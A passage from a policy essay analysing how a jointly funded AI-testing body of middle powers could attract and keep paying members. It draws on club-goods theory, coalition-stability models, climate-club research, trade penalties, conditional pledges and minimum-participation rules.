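The testing body's early warnings may also have to compete with warnings from developers. BetaKit reports that the companies that signed the Paris declaration in November 2026 promised to provide early warnings themselves, and ABC Color reports that the signatories agreed to strengthen the means of giving them. If the companies keep their promises, a government may hear about a danger from the developer before the testing body finishes its report.

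The right to request a test is easier to restrict to paying members than the results are. If Kenya pays for a test in Kiswahili and the results become public, non-paying Tanzania can read them, but it cannot request a test for the frauds that worry its own police. A member could request a test on an ally's behalf, but doing so would use up its own place in the queue.

Training is valuable but hard to take back. A government could join for two years, send ten officials to work with the testers, and leave once they had learned the job. Their knowledge would go out of date as models changed, so the government would have some reason to rejoin. The body could also require members to commit for several years before it accepted their staff.

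The body can keep non-payers off its computers almost completely, but governments can rent computing power elsewhere. Access is therefore worth little more than the rent it saves, unless the computers are secure enough to hold an unreleased model. The body can also deny non-payers a vote entirely, but a vote loses value as the club grows, since one vote in ten decides less than one in five.

### When withholding a warning hurts the members

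Suppose the testers find that a new model can break into payment software used by banks in both member and non-member countries. One non-member could have joined for 7 a year. If the body doesn't warn that country, there is a one-in-five chance that criminals will enter through its banks and cause the members 50 in damage. The members' expected loss is 10, which is more than the fee, so they are better off warning the non-member even though it hasn't paid.

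Staying silent could still benefit the members if it persuaded the outsider to join permanently. At a discount factor of 0.9, payments of 7 a year from next year onwards are worth 63 today. But the members would have to let an attack spread that they might have prevented, and then explain this to their own citizens. An outsider that doubts they would let the attack spread has no reason to pay. NATO's large members faced much the same problem with their small allies.

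Refusing to run a test is different because it saves staff time. The members lose nothing by carrying out the threat and have a shorter queue for their own tests, so outsiders should believe it. In general, a threat to exclude is credible when the good is crowded. Excluding someone from an uncrowded good saves the members nothing, and it harms them if the outsider's safety affects theirs.

Exclusion can also be wasteful even when it does no harm to members. Suppose a finished briefing would be worth 5 to a state outside the club and would cost almost nothing to send. If the body withholds the briefing to protect its income, that benefit of 5 is lost. Buchanan's model mostly avoids this problem because, in its usual form, people left out of one club can form another just like it. But a state outside the testing body might have no similar body to join.

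A shared body would probably find it harder to withhold information than a single country would. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that a single state faces few internal limits on keeping AI technology to itself, whereas members with different interests make "blanket withholding harder to sustain". They consider this an advantage because it spreads technology more widely. It would be a weakness for a body that relied on fees, since each member might want to exempt a neighbour or trading partner.

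Strict exclusion would also conflict with what many likely members have asked for. In September 2026, leaders including those of Canada, Germany and Australia called for trusted evaluation in every region, which they hope will stop the gap between countries from widening (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Letting poorer states in for free would ease the conflict and might not cost much. In the ten-state example, the four smallest pay only about 14 of the 100. If they paid nothing, the other states' rate would rise from 69 to 80 pence per pound of benefit, so those states would still gain by paying. However, more of their benefit would have to be exclusive to members to keep them from leaving.

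### Publishing summaries and charging for detail

The Paris signatories promise to publish their non-sensitive findings in a repository open to everyone. Each published finding protects more people and removes a reason to pay. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's communiqué set no timetable or penalties, so the pressure to publish may not be strong at first.

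A testing body could respond by publishing a short summary of each test and giving the details only to paying members. For example, the public might learn that a model gives real help with attacks on hospital networks and that its safeguards are weak. Members would also learn which attacks worked, how the testers got round the safeguards, and what hospitals can change in their own systems. Much of this detail would have to stay secret anyway because criminals could use it, so charging for it would not require the body to hide anything it could safely publish.

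But a summary may contain most of what a government needs. If the summary warns hospitals not to use a model, a health ministry can act on the warning without knowing how the tests worked. The detail is useful mainly to a government with technical staff who can repeat the tests or repair its systems. A country without such staff would have little reason to pay for the detail, even if it depended heavily on the summaries.

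Charging for detail would also tempt the body to call too many findings sensitive. The Paris declaration makes this possible because it exempts sensitive findings from publication. An outside panel could check a sample of the withheld findings, or the body could promise to publish each one after a fixed period unless it gave a reason not to. A delay of a few months would give members some advantage and do outsiders little harm if the findings were not urgent.

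Members could agree in advance to send warnings of urgent dangers immediately to everyone who needs them, whether or not they pay. Members would give up the threat of withholding these warnings, but few outsiders would have believed it. They would also avoid arguing during an emergency over which countries deserved to know. The body would then have to earn its fees by offering paying members detailed reports, tests on request, training and voting rights.

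Those fees would also have to pay for the public summaries and warnings. Olson thought large groups could support a public good this way. But a private testing company could offer governments the same tests for less because it would not have to fund the public work. A shared body could compete only if it had something a company lacked, such as the trust of several governments, access to secret intelligence, or a verdict that several countries accepted. This limits what exclusion can achieve, since governments could buy the most exclusive services from a company, and the body cannot charge directly for the public work that most needs joint funding.

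### What other AI proposals would offer members

Several proposals for international AI institutions try to attract members with exclusive benefits. They show which rewards are available and who controls them, although none is for a testing body of middle powers.

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) come closest to the two-level design in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. They note that AI safety may be underfunded because it is a public good, and describe an international research project modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. The project would publish its safety findings for everyone, while its members could jointly own other commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

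This division is attractive because withholding a commercial invention doesn't put anyone in danger. But nearly everything a testing body learned would be a safety finding, so it would have little left to license. Its software might have some commercial value, but Britain already gives Inspect away. Ho and colleagues also note that a club of like-minded countries can make decisions more easily but may find it harder to recruit others later.

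The reward in Belfield's proposal is access to the advanced chips that companies need to train frontier models. An international agency would check whether each country regulated frontier AI properly, and countries that failed could not import large numbers of the best chips. Belfield argues that the supply is easy to control because many steps in making the chips each depend on one to three companies, in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country could not comply for one year, stock up and then leave, as it could if the reward were trained staff.

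Test results have the same advantage, but a testing body without the United States could not offer the chips. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could in theory withhold equipment or parts, but that would start a trade dispute with much more at stake than a testing budget. Belfield's scheme also rewards countries for regulating AI, not for contributing money, so it would not by itself pay for any tests.

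Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers, which they call "bridge powers", to build frontier models together. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and their access and licensing rights could depend on how much they gave. Companies in member countries would get cheap, guaranteed use of the models. Countries could join at different levels, from founding member to research partner.

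Such access would be worth a lot to industry, and the partnership could cut off a country that stopped paying as long as the model stayed on the partnership's own computers. But the plan would cost far more than testing. Abecassis and colleagues project that a single leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, more than seventy times what the British institute received for 2025/26, though they warn that such estimates are unreliable. The partnership would also depend on American chips, so the United States could obstruct it without being a member.

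*Capability club*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), proposes a more modest arrangement in which the European Union would let other middle powers use the large computing centres it plans to build, for which it has set aside €20 billion. In return, they would pay a reasonable amount and open their own computing centres to Europeans. Possible partners include Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Running tests takes far less computing power than training a frontier model, so a small share of these centres could serve a testing body, although ECFR does not suggest this use.

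ECFR advises middle powers to start with AI development before governance, because most of them were not interested in joint governance when it published the proposal in early 2026. The declarations of that autumn suggest that interest has grown. ECFR's two examples of countries that preferred innovation were Japan and India. Japan took part in the Paris meeting in November, while India signed neither the declaration nor the September appeal. But attending a meeting requires very little of a government, so ECFR may still be right about what governments will pay for.

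### What a body without the United States could supply

A testing body of middle powers could offer its members tests on request, training, a vote on priorities and some computing time. It could test any publicly downloadable model, and others if their developers allowed it. It could also offer detailed findings, though some would reach outsiders through allies. It could not offer chips, a frontier model of its own or, by itself, access to unreleased American models.

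The available benefits would appeal most to countries without their own institute, and many of those would pay small fees. In the ten-state example, the six smallest states together pay only about 28 of the 100. Larger states would have to pay the rest, but they can already train testers and choose their own priorities at home.

Governments have shown a similar reluctance to share commando squads. Economists have suggested that countries at risk of terrorism could share squads and pay for each deployment, which would save money because a national squad may rarely be needed. Most governments still keep their own, presumably because a government facing an attack does not want to wait while another country uses the squad.

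AI testing is easier to share than a commando squad, because all members with the same question can use the result of one test. But if a worrying new model appeared, each government would also want tests covering its own banks, hospitals and languages, all in the same week. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer cooperation on assessing risks, but according to Libnanews she also pointed to the expertise of Japan's own institute and said states could monitor models in different ways. A government with that view might pay a shared body for language or specialist tests it could not provide itself, while keeping its most urgent work at home.

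## When do members stay and outsiders join?

A government that keeps its most urgent testing at home could still join a shared body for the rest, and leave once the fee seemed too high. Economists call a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). Claude d'Aspremont and three colleagues introduced these conditions in 1983 to study price-fixing. A firm that leaves a cartel can sell as much as it likes while the others keep prices high, much as a state that leaves a treaty still benefits from what the remaining members do.

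Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco applied the tests to environmental treaties in 1993. No authority above states can enforce such a treaty, so it lasts only if its members want to keep it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) used two models. In one, countries decide once whether to sign. In the other, they deal with each other indefinitely and can threaten only punishments they would still want to carry out later. In both models, a treaty achieves little when many countries share the resource.

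### Why no more than three states stay

Suppose several identical states each choose how much testing to do. Each state gains bQ from the total amount of testing, Q, regardless of which states did it. Doing q units of testing costs a state cq²/2, so each unit costs more than the last.

An outsider considers only its own gain and stops testing at q = b/c. Members of a coalition choose the effort that is best for all of them together. One more unit of testing is worth b to each of the s members, so each member tests until q = sb/c. With effort measured in units of b/c and gains in units of b²/c, an outsider does 1 unit of testing and a member does s units.

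Now suppose one member leaves. Its own effort falls from s to 1, and each of the other s − 1 members cuts its effort by 1 because it no longer takes the leaver's benefit into account. Total testing falls by 2(s − 1), which is also what the leaver loses in benefits. But its costs fall from s²/2 to 1/2, a saving of (s² − 1)/2. It therefore stays only if

(s² − 1)/2 ≤ 2(s − 1), which simplifies to (s − 1)(s − 3) ≤ 0.

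This is true only when s is between 1 and 3, so at most three states stay. The numbers for ten states are as follows.

| Members | Total testing | Net gain of each member | Net gain of each outsider | What a member would gain by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 4 |
| 6 | 40 | 22 | 39.5 | 7.5 |
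| 8 | 66 | 34 | 65.5 | 17.5 |
| 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 24 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | None outside | 31.5 |

Without a coalition, the ten states would do 10 units of testing in total. A coalition of three raises that to 16, still far below the 100 that would be best for everyone. Each state would be more than four times as well off in a coalition of all ten as in a coalition of three, but any one of them could do better still by leaving.

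In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) derives the same limit for countries that cut their emissions and points out that b and c do not affect it. If testing became twice as valuable, the gains from staying and from leaving would grow in the same proportion, so a more dangerous generation of AI models would not by itself produce a larger coalition.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, adds that identical countries could form several small groups at once. Ten such countries would split into five pairs, and the average carbon price would reach only a fifth of the efficient level. Studies nearly always find that coalitions are either small or shallow, a pattern he calls the "small coalition paradox". Existing AI arrangements look rather similar. Britain and Canada have a fairly close partnership, while the Network requires little of its ten members. But these two examples are weak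 evidence for the model, since Britain and Canada were close allies long before they had AI institutes.

### How large an exclusive benefit would have to be

The standard model has only a public good. Suppose each member also receives an exclusive benefit worth e, in the same units of b²/c, which it loses if it leaves. It now stays if

s² − 4s + 3 ≤ 2e.

This extension is an illustration, not a published result. The last column of the table gives e, the smallest exclusive benefit per member that would keep members from leaving each group. It is 7.5 for a group of six and 24 for a group of nine.

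In a group of six, each member's testing costs it 18, so the exclusive benefit must cover about 42 per cent of the cost. In a group of nine, the share is about 59 per cent, and it rises towards 100 per cent as the group grows. If each member's contribution cost it £15 million a year, exclusive benefits worth a little over £6 million to each member would keep six states in the group, while nine would need almost £9 million each.

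A member may stay even if the exclusive benefit is smaller than its contribution, because the other members would do less testing if it left, and it would lose from that reduction. Leaving would be more attractive if the others kept testing as much as before.

The calculation also assumes that e stays the same as the group grows. But a place in the testing queue or a vote on priorities is worth less when there are more members, and a larger group needs a larger reward to stay together. A body that relied on those two benefits would probably stop growing well before it reached nine members.

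### Why the fixed-cost example was more hopeful

The ten unequal states in the earlier example did somewhat better. A, B, C and D could pay 100 for a body worth 105 to them. Their group passes both tests, because the body would close if any of the four left, and E would have to pay for something it already gets for free if it joined. The group of A, B, D, E and F also passes.

The models differ mainly in what a member loses by leaving. If the testing body has a fixed cost, it shuts down when a pivotal member leaves, and that member loses all of its benefits. If members can adjust their effort, testing continues on a smaller scale and the leaver still benefits from it.

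When the cost of testing is fixed, a newcomer lowers each member's share. When members can adjust their effort, a newcomer raises the other members' costs, because the group wants more testing when more members benefit from it, and everyone has to do more. Going from three members to four raises each member's cost from 4.5 to 8. Each newcomer therefore makes leaving more attractive.

At first, a testing body would look more like the fixed-cost case. It needs enough specialists, a secure site and enough computing power before anyone can trust its results, and a founding member that withdrew could end the project. Once it passed that minimum, its budget would be adjustable, as the British institute's is.

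The fixed-cost model is therefore the better guide to whether a few states can found a body, and the treaty model to how far they can expand it. When a body has just enough money to be useful, every member has a strong reason to stay, but the body could close if one member's newly elected government withdrew. A body with more money would survive that withdrawal, which also makes leaving less risky for its members.

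### How a larger group might hold together

Actual treaties often have far more than three members, and almost every country belongs to the Paris Agreement on climate change. Harstad discusses several changes to the model that could explain this.

More members may stay if each promises less, a result that Michael Finus and Stefan Maus described in 2008 as "modesty may pay". Suppose members agree to do only half of what would be best for them jointly, so that in a group of s members each does s/2 units instead of s. In a group of six, each would do 3. A member that left would save 4 in costs and lose 4.5 in benefits, so it would stay. A seventh member would gain by leaving. The six members and four outsiders would do 22 units of testing in total, compared with 16 when only three members join and do what is jointly best for them. Founders of a testing body could apply this by starting with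 a limited programme, such as tests in members' languages, and leaving the more expensive work to national institutes.

Members may also foresee that others would follow them out, whereas the standard model assumes that a state that leaves expects everyone else to stay. In a group of five, each member gains 17.5, and a member that left would get 21.5 if the other four stayed. But a group of four is unstable, so another member would leave, and the first leaver would end up with 15.5. A member that foresaw this would stay. By the same reasoning, a group of eight is stable, because one departure would set off others until only five members were left. This is far more hopeful than a limit of three, but it depends on every government expecting the others to leave in turn. If a leaver expected habit or loyalty to keep its former partners in, the group would be less stable.

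The length of an agreement can also affect how many countries join. In Harstad's climate model, countries agree on emissions, but each decides alone how much to invest in clean technology. A country that has invested heavily can cut emissions cheaply, so the others ask it to cut more in the next round of talks. Knowing this, every country invests too little just before the talks. The full group avoids this problem by signing a long agreement. If one country stays out, the others sign a short agreement, hoping it will join the next one, and the low investment that follows also hurts the country that stayed out. This makes staying out less attractive, so a larger group can form.

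A testing body might have a similar problem if it asked governments with strong national teams to contribute more, since that would discourage governments from training testers before each review. The rest of the mechanism fits less well, because a testing body needs several years of secure funding to hire specialists. Its members therefore might not choose a short agreement merely because one state was missing.

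### Penalties for staying out

Nordhaus doubted that any treaty could achieve large cuts in emissions unless countries lost something by staying outside it. Ending the treaty after one violation would also punish the members that had complied, and they would be unlikely to end it over a violation by a small country. He therefore looked for a penalty unrelated to climate and chose a trade penalty.

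In William Nordhaus's proposed climate club, members keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. He preferred the uniform tariff to a duty on the carbon in each product because such a duty would miss most emissions. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so a carbon duty would put almost no pressure on its coal-fired power stations.

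He tested the idea in a model with 15 regions, including the United States, China, the European Union and India. He combined four target prices, from $12.50 to $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, with eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10 per cent. His test of stability was stricter than d'Aspremont's because it also ruled out any coalition that several regions acting together could profitably leave or join.

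With no tariff, no region joined at any target carbon price. At target prices of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 2 or 3 per cent was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff secured more than 90 per cent of the possible gain. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region, because many preferred paying the tariff to making expensive emissions cuts. At medium tariff rates, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target.

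The American figures show why a small tariff can have a large effect. Suppose the target is $25 and all the other rich countries have joined. Without a tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion in trade by staying out and gain $36.7 billion by joining, mainly from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders. Joining would then make it $44.1 billion a year better off.

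Canada joined in 88 per cent of the 40 combinations that included a tariff, the European Union in 83 per cent, the United States in 70, China in 63 and South Africa in 45. Countries that trade a lot and can cut emissions cheaply were the most willing to join.

Members of Nordhaus's club would want to carry out their threat to impose tariffs on nonmembers because a group of large buyers can shift part of a tariff's cost onto foreign sellers. This makes the threat more credible than a testing body's threat to withhold an urgent warning.

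The model also assumes that penalised countries do not retaliate. Nordhaus wanted new trade rules that would allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but a country that refused to join the club could also reject the rules. Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues (2017), in *The Club Approach*, doubt that all members of the World Trade Organization would agree even to a special exception for climate clubs, since countries need such clubs precisely because they disagree. Nordhaus presented his results as an extended example, not a specific treaty proposal, and warned of serious dangers to open trade.

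He also ruled out payments between members. Suppose three countries together gain 300 and a majority can decide how to divide it. They might start with 100 each, but two could then vote for 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third could offer one of them more, and the bargaining might never end. A testing body could face the same problem if it negotiated a separate discount with each member, though a published formula would make repeated bargaining harder.

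### Clubs that start small

Nordhaus started with a complete design for a climate club and asked who would join. Hovi and colleagues later asked whether a club could grow from a few keen founders if it rewarded members instead of penalising outsiders.

Their simulation has 141 participants, counting the European Union as one. Each member must spend at least 1 per cent of its gross domestic product on reducing emissions, which Hovi and colleagues considered more politically realistic than Nordhaus's common carbon price. In return, members give each other favourable terms of trade. These terms are worth more as the club's combined economy grows. Founders are willing to join at a loss, but they leave if the finished club makes them worse off than having no club. Other countries join only if their benefits exceed the cost.

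Under these rules, each new member can make joining more attractive to others. The country that needs the smallest reward joins first and makes the club's market larger. That may be enough to draw in a country that needed slightly more, and so on. Members can also promise to cut their own emissions further if a particular country joins. Hovi and colleagues found that these promises and the trade benefits worked best together.

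Researchers studying climate clubs concluded that a club with only a few founders could eventually become very effective if the founders had a large enough share of the world's emissions and income. The United States or the European Union could start one alone under some conditions, but China could not. If the two started one together, they could often persuade China to join out of self-interest.

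The result for the European Union is encouraging for middle powers because the club grows without either of the two largest emitters among its founders. However, the European Union could offer access to one of the world's largest markets, while a testing body could offer only its own services. The simulation also assumes that every country knows the costs and benefits and believes the others' promises. Hovi and colleagues cite a review that found seventeen actual climate clubs to be little more than places to talk.

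The snowball effect requires a benefit that becomes more valuable as members join. For a testing body, that benefit is most likely a verdict that many governments accept. The more governments accepted it, the more reason developers would have to cooperate, and their cooperation would improve the body's work, which could attract more governments. An outsider could still copy a published verdict without joining, so this benefit might help more with attracting developers than with collecting fees.

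### Penalties in proposals for AI

In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack recommend using trade penalties in AI regulation. Trager (2023) and eleven co-authors set out the full plan in a longer report. A new International AI Organization would check whether each country's rules for civilian AI met international standards and whether the country enforced them. It would certify countries and leave them to regulate their own companies.

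A certified country would have to ban imports of goods that incorporate AI from uncertified countries. The organisation could also require its members to stop selling uncertified countries specialised chips and other things needed to build AI. Trager and colleagues took the idea of certifying countries from the international bodies that oversee aviation and shipping and combat money laundering.

Because the ban on trade with uncertified countries is one of the standards, a member that breaks it could lose its own certificate and therefore its trade with all the other members. This gives each member a reason to help punish free-riders. Under ordinary sanctions, by contrast, each state hopes that the others will give up their trade while it keeps its own.

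Trager and colleagues think a few major players could start the organisation, but much would depend on which ones. If the United States and China were both uncertified, members would have to stop importing American software and Chinese electronics that contained AI. As companies put AI into more products, the ban would cover more of members' trade. A group of middle powers might penalise itself more than anyone else.

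A more drastic proposal would have middle powers sign a binding agreement to stop anyone from developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The plan does not assume that either superpower would cooperate at first. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software and stop buying AI services from outsiders. If a country continued forbidden research, members would jointly impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence, as if they had suffered an armed attack.

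The middle-power plan is meant to complement a system for verifying that countries have stopped, such as the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI. But MIRI's agreement would begin with a coalition led by the United States and China, while the middle-power plan is meant to put pressure on both from outside.

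The agreement would take effect only once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population, so that no country would have to provoke a superpower almost alone. The European Union, Britain, Japan and Canada together have roughly a quarter of world output but less than a tenth of the population. To meet the population threshold, they would need India, which has signed neither of the autumn's declarations, or several other populous countries.

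### Could middle powers penalise the United States or China?

A single middle power would find it hard to sustain a tariff war with the United States. Canada's exports to the United States are worth roughly a fifth of Canadian national income, while US exports to Canada are worth less than 2 per cent of US national income. If each country put the same tariff on the other's goods, Canada would suffer far more.

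A large group would be in a stronger position. The European Union, Britain, Japan and Canada have a combined economy about as large as the American one, so a joint tariff would hurt the United States. But American retaliation would hurt some members more than others, and Washington could offer to exempt whichever member was most exposed. The penalty would then have the same free-rider problem as the testing budget, with much larger sums at stake.

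The United States can also withhold things that are hard to replace. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes an order that required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner anywhere could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, including American customers. If Washington is willing to accept that kind of disruption at home, middle powers cannot count on it to keep supplying them merely because retaliation would hurt American companies.

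Middle powers control parts of the supply chain. MIRI argues that an agreement can be effective without worldwide membership if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are important to chipmaking, as Belfield's proposal to restrict chip supplies recognised. But many of the largest cloud companies are American, as is much of the chip design work, so middle powers would have only part of the leverage that MIRI describes.

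Forethought, a research organisation, recommends nearly the opposite approach. It argues that middle powers should help the United States stay ahead of China and use their importance to the United States as leverage for a better position. This would avoid a trade war, but it would be awkward for a testing body that wanted to appear independent of both countries.

### Does a body that only tests need penalties?

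A shared testing body could probably manage without penalties on non-members. Nordhaus's climate club needed a penalty large enough to outweigh the $8.2 billion a year that the United States would save by staying out. If four states split a budget the size of the British institute's, each would pay about $22 million, which is nearly 400 times less. A modest benefit reserved for members could offset much of that cost, and a pivotal member might not need one.

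A trade penalty would also be out of proportion to the offence. Even a 1 per cent tariff on $10 billion of imports would raise $100 million, several times the unpaid fee. Nordhaus thought climate change was serious enough to justify trade penalties, but that they "should not be used for every worthy initiative".

Penalties could even break up a coalition that would otherwise last, because a government might be willing to pay for AI evaluations but not to risk its exports for them. A group with as small a surplus as A, B, C and D have could not withstand much retaliation.

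The members would lose little by letting the absent powers free-ride. A published report on a dangerous model is just as useful to Canada if American officials read it too. As long as the members can cover the cost themselves, the main harm from free-riding is that other middle powers may wonder why they should pay when a much richer country does not.

Members might need to apply more pressure to get a government to act on the results, for example by ordering a company to withdraw a model. They could start by refusing to use the model in their own hospitals and ministries, which would put pressure on the developer without penalising the rest of its country's trade. Each member government could do this under its own purchasing rules, and the testing body would only have to supply the evidence.

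## Which funding rules keep contributions up?

If a testing body doesn't penalize outsiders, its founders have to make paying attractive through the treaty itself. They can decide when the body collects money, how it divides the costs, and what a member loses by paying late or leaving. Some of these rules help mainly at the founding, while others matter only once the body is running.

### Pledges with a refund

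Under a conditional pledge, each government says what it will pay if total pledges reach a target. If they do, the collector takes the money, and if they don't, each government keeps its own. Some crowdfunding websites work this way.

In *Provision of Public Goods*, Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) studied this rule using the example of a group that wants a streetlight. They found that if the light is worth more to the group than it costs, the pledges will add up to exactly the cost, and nobody will pay more than the light is worth to them. The result depends on strong assumptions, but it contradicts the usual view that voluntary payments always leave a public good underfunded.

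In the earlier example, the four states that value a testing body most value it at 40 (A), 30 (B), 20 (C) and 15 (D), and it costs 100. Suppose A, B and C pay 38, 29 and 19, but D pays nothing. The total is only 86, so the body cannot open, and A loses its 38 unless the payments are refunded. A refund rule therefore lets A pledge safely before it knows what D will do.

The refund also limits what each state can sensibly pledge.

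| State | Value of the body | Most the others would pledge | Sensible range for its own pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 65 | 35 to 40 |
| B | 30 | 75 | 25 to 30 |
| C | 20 | 85 | 15 to 20 |
| D | 15 | 90 | 10 to 15 |

No state would pledge more than the body is worth to it. State A therefore knows that the others will pledge at most 65 together, and that the total can be reached only if A pledges at least 35. If A does so and the total still falls short, it pays nothing.

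The four lowest pledges add up to only 85, so the total could still fall short. Bagnoli and Lipman rule this out by assuming that each participant allows for a small chance that the others will pledge more than expected. Under that assumption, if the total is short, at least one participant does better by offering more.

Governments may not reason so carefully. Even with a refund, the four could get stuck with nobody paying, which Bagnoli and Lipman rule out only through their assumptions about how people reason. They also assume that everyone knows what the good is worth to everyone else. Without that knowledge, states could bluff as before. If each of the four pledged just 5 per cent less than its true value, the total would be 99.75 and the collector would return all of it.

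In laboratory games with a funding threshold, groups typically reach the target about 40 to 60 per cent of the time. People contribute more when the good is worth more relative to its cost. The ratio of value to cost is 1.05 for A, B, C and D, and 1.45 for all ten states in the example. Founders should therefore invite more states to pledge than they need, even though some members of a larger group could later leave without forcing the body to close.

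A refund does not make the burden fair. Pledges of 40, 30, 20 and 10 would also fund the body, but D would get the whole surplus and the six smaller states would pay nothing.

### Raising money in steps

The rule becomes less reliable if the group also has to decide how much of the good to buy. In one of Bagnoli and Lipman's examples, two people each value a first streetlight at 1 and a second at 0.7. One light costs 1 and two cost 2.3. Both lights are worth buying, since the second adds 1.4 in value and 1.3 in cost. But to buy both, at least one person must pay 1.15 or more. That person would gain by paying 1 less, because they would lose only the second light, which is worth 0.7 to them.

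Bagnoli and Lipman's solution is to raise the money in rounds. The group pays for the first light, then holds a new collection for the second, with its own target and refund. If one person pledges slightly less, the group can then lose a whole light. A testing body could likewise raise money first for a core team and a secure site, then for language tests or work on agents.

The steps have to be large, because if every extra pound buys slightly more testing, a state that cuts its pledge loses very little testing. Bagnoli and Lipman show that the group may then end up with only as much testing as its keenest member would have bought alone.

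Contributors also have to believe the funding target. Suppose A, B, C and D pay 100 in total, but know only that trustworthy testing requires a minimum of between 60 and 140, with every figure equally likely. The body has a 50 per cent chance of working. If D withholds its 14, the chance falls to 32.5 per cent, and D loses only about 2.6 in expected benefits. D would therefore rather keep its money, although it would pay the 14 if it knew the minimum was exactly 100. A detailed, independently checked budget could therefore help keep contributions up as much as a refund would.

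### Requiring a minimum number of members

Many treaties take effect only once enough countries have joined. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) note in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* that the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, required at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the 1986 consumption of ozone-depleting substances. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) treats these requirements as the treaty version of a funding target. They help a state that is unsure whether others will cooperate, because its signature does not bind it until enough of them have signed.

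*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) models how countries choose the minimum number of signatories for a treaty. Countries first agree on the minimum, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. In equilibrium, some countries sign and others stay out, and the minimum keeps the signatories from leaving. Countries that don't intend to sign may still vote for a minimum, since they benefit if the treaty succeeds.

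The earlier example of ten identical states shows why a minimum membership can help. In a coalition of six, each member gains 22, but a member that left would gain 29.5 if the other five carried on. Suppose the treaty dissolves the coalition if it has fewer than six members. A member that left would then gain only 9.5, because all ten states would go back to acting alone, so leaving would reduce its gain by 12.5 instead of raising it by 7.5.

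But dissolving the coalition would leave each of the other five with 9.5 instead of 17.5. They would do better to amend the treaty and carry on, so a government that expects them to do that can leave safely.

The threat is believable for A, B, C and D, since any three of them would be better off closing the body than paying for it. In *Not It*, McEvoy reaches the same conclusion for identical players, finding that one departure ends cooperation only in the smallest group that can profit from it. The clause is therefore most convincing when any member's departure would end cooperation even without the clause.

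Credibility is much less of a problem before the body opens, because nobody has to close anything. Founders could recreate this situation later by giving the body a mandate that expires every four years unless governments paying at least 90 per cent of the budget renew it. The members could still change the rule, but the body would close by default, and each government would have to actively decide to continue.

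The minimum should also cover funding. If a treaty took effect once any four members joined, it could start with four small states that cannot pay for the testing body. A testing treaty might therefore copy the Montreal Protocol and set two minimums, one for the number of members and one for their share of the budget. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015) finds that requiring every country to join would be efficient even if countries differ. For a testing body, that rule would give the United States and China a veto.

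Founders may also disagree about how high to set the minimum. In *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016), a worldwide survey of delegates to climate negotiations, small countries with little bargaining power tended to prefer large minimums, perhaps to ensure that large countries would also be bound.

### Do people accept a deal that others can exploit?

The models assume that a state will join a group that leaves it better off, even if outsiders gain more, but experiments suggest that people often refuse to join such groups.

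Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, put people in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 points to keep or put into a common fund. In one version, each point in the fund paid 0.4 points to every player, so contributing raised the group's total but left the giver with less. Before contributing, players could volunteer for an organisation whose members had to put in all 20 points. It cost 2 points to run, and it formed only if every volunteer approved it after learning how many had volunteered.

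With three members, each member would end the round with about 23 points, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. The player who stayed out could keep all 20 points and end with 44. With four members, each would end with 31.5. A player who cared only about points would therefore accept an organisation of three.

In practice, groups with three volunteers approved the organisation only 23 per cent of the time. Groups with four approved it 69 per cent of the time, rising to 94 per cent in the last five rounds. Of the organisations that formed, 83 per cent included everyone. The pattern was similar in a more generous version, in which each point paid 0.65 to every player. Two members were enough to profit in that version, but groups with two or three volunteers approved the organisation less than 40 per cent of the time.

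The option to form an organisation still helped. In the 0.4 version, players contributed 10.6 points on average, compared with 5.0 in groups without it. In the 0.65 version, the averages were 14.1 and 12.4, a difference that could be due to chance.

These results partly answer the doubt about minimum-participation clauses. Kosfeld and colleagues had questioned whether players who cared only about money could credibly threaten to reject a smaller group. Their participants repeatedly rejected smaller groups, apparently because they disliked being exploited. A government that expects this reaction has a stronger reason to join.

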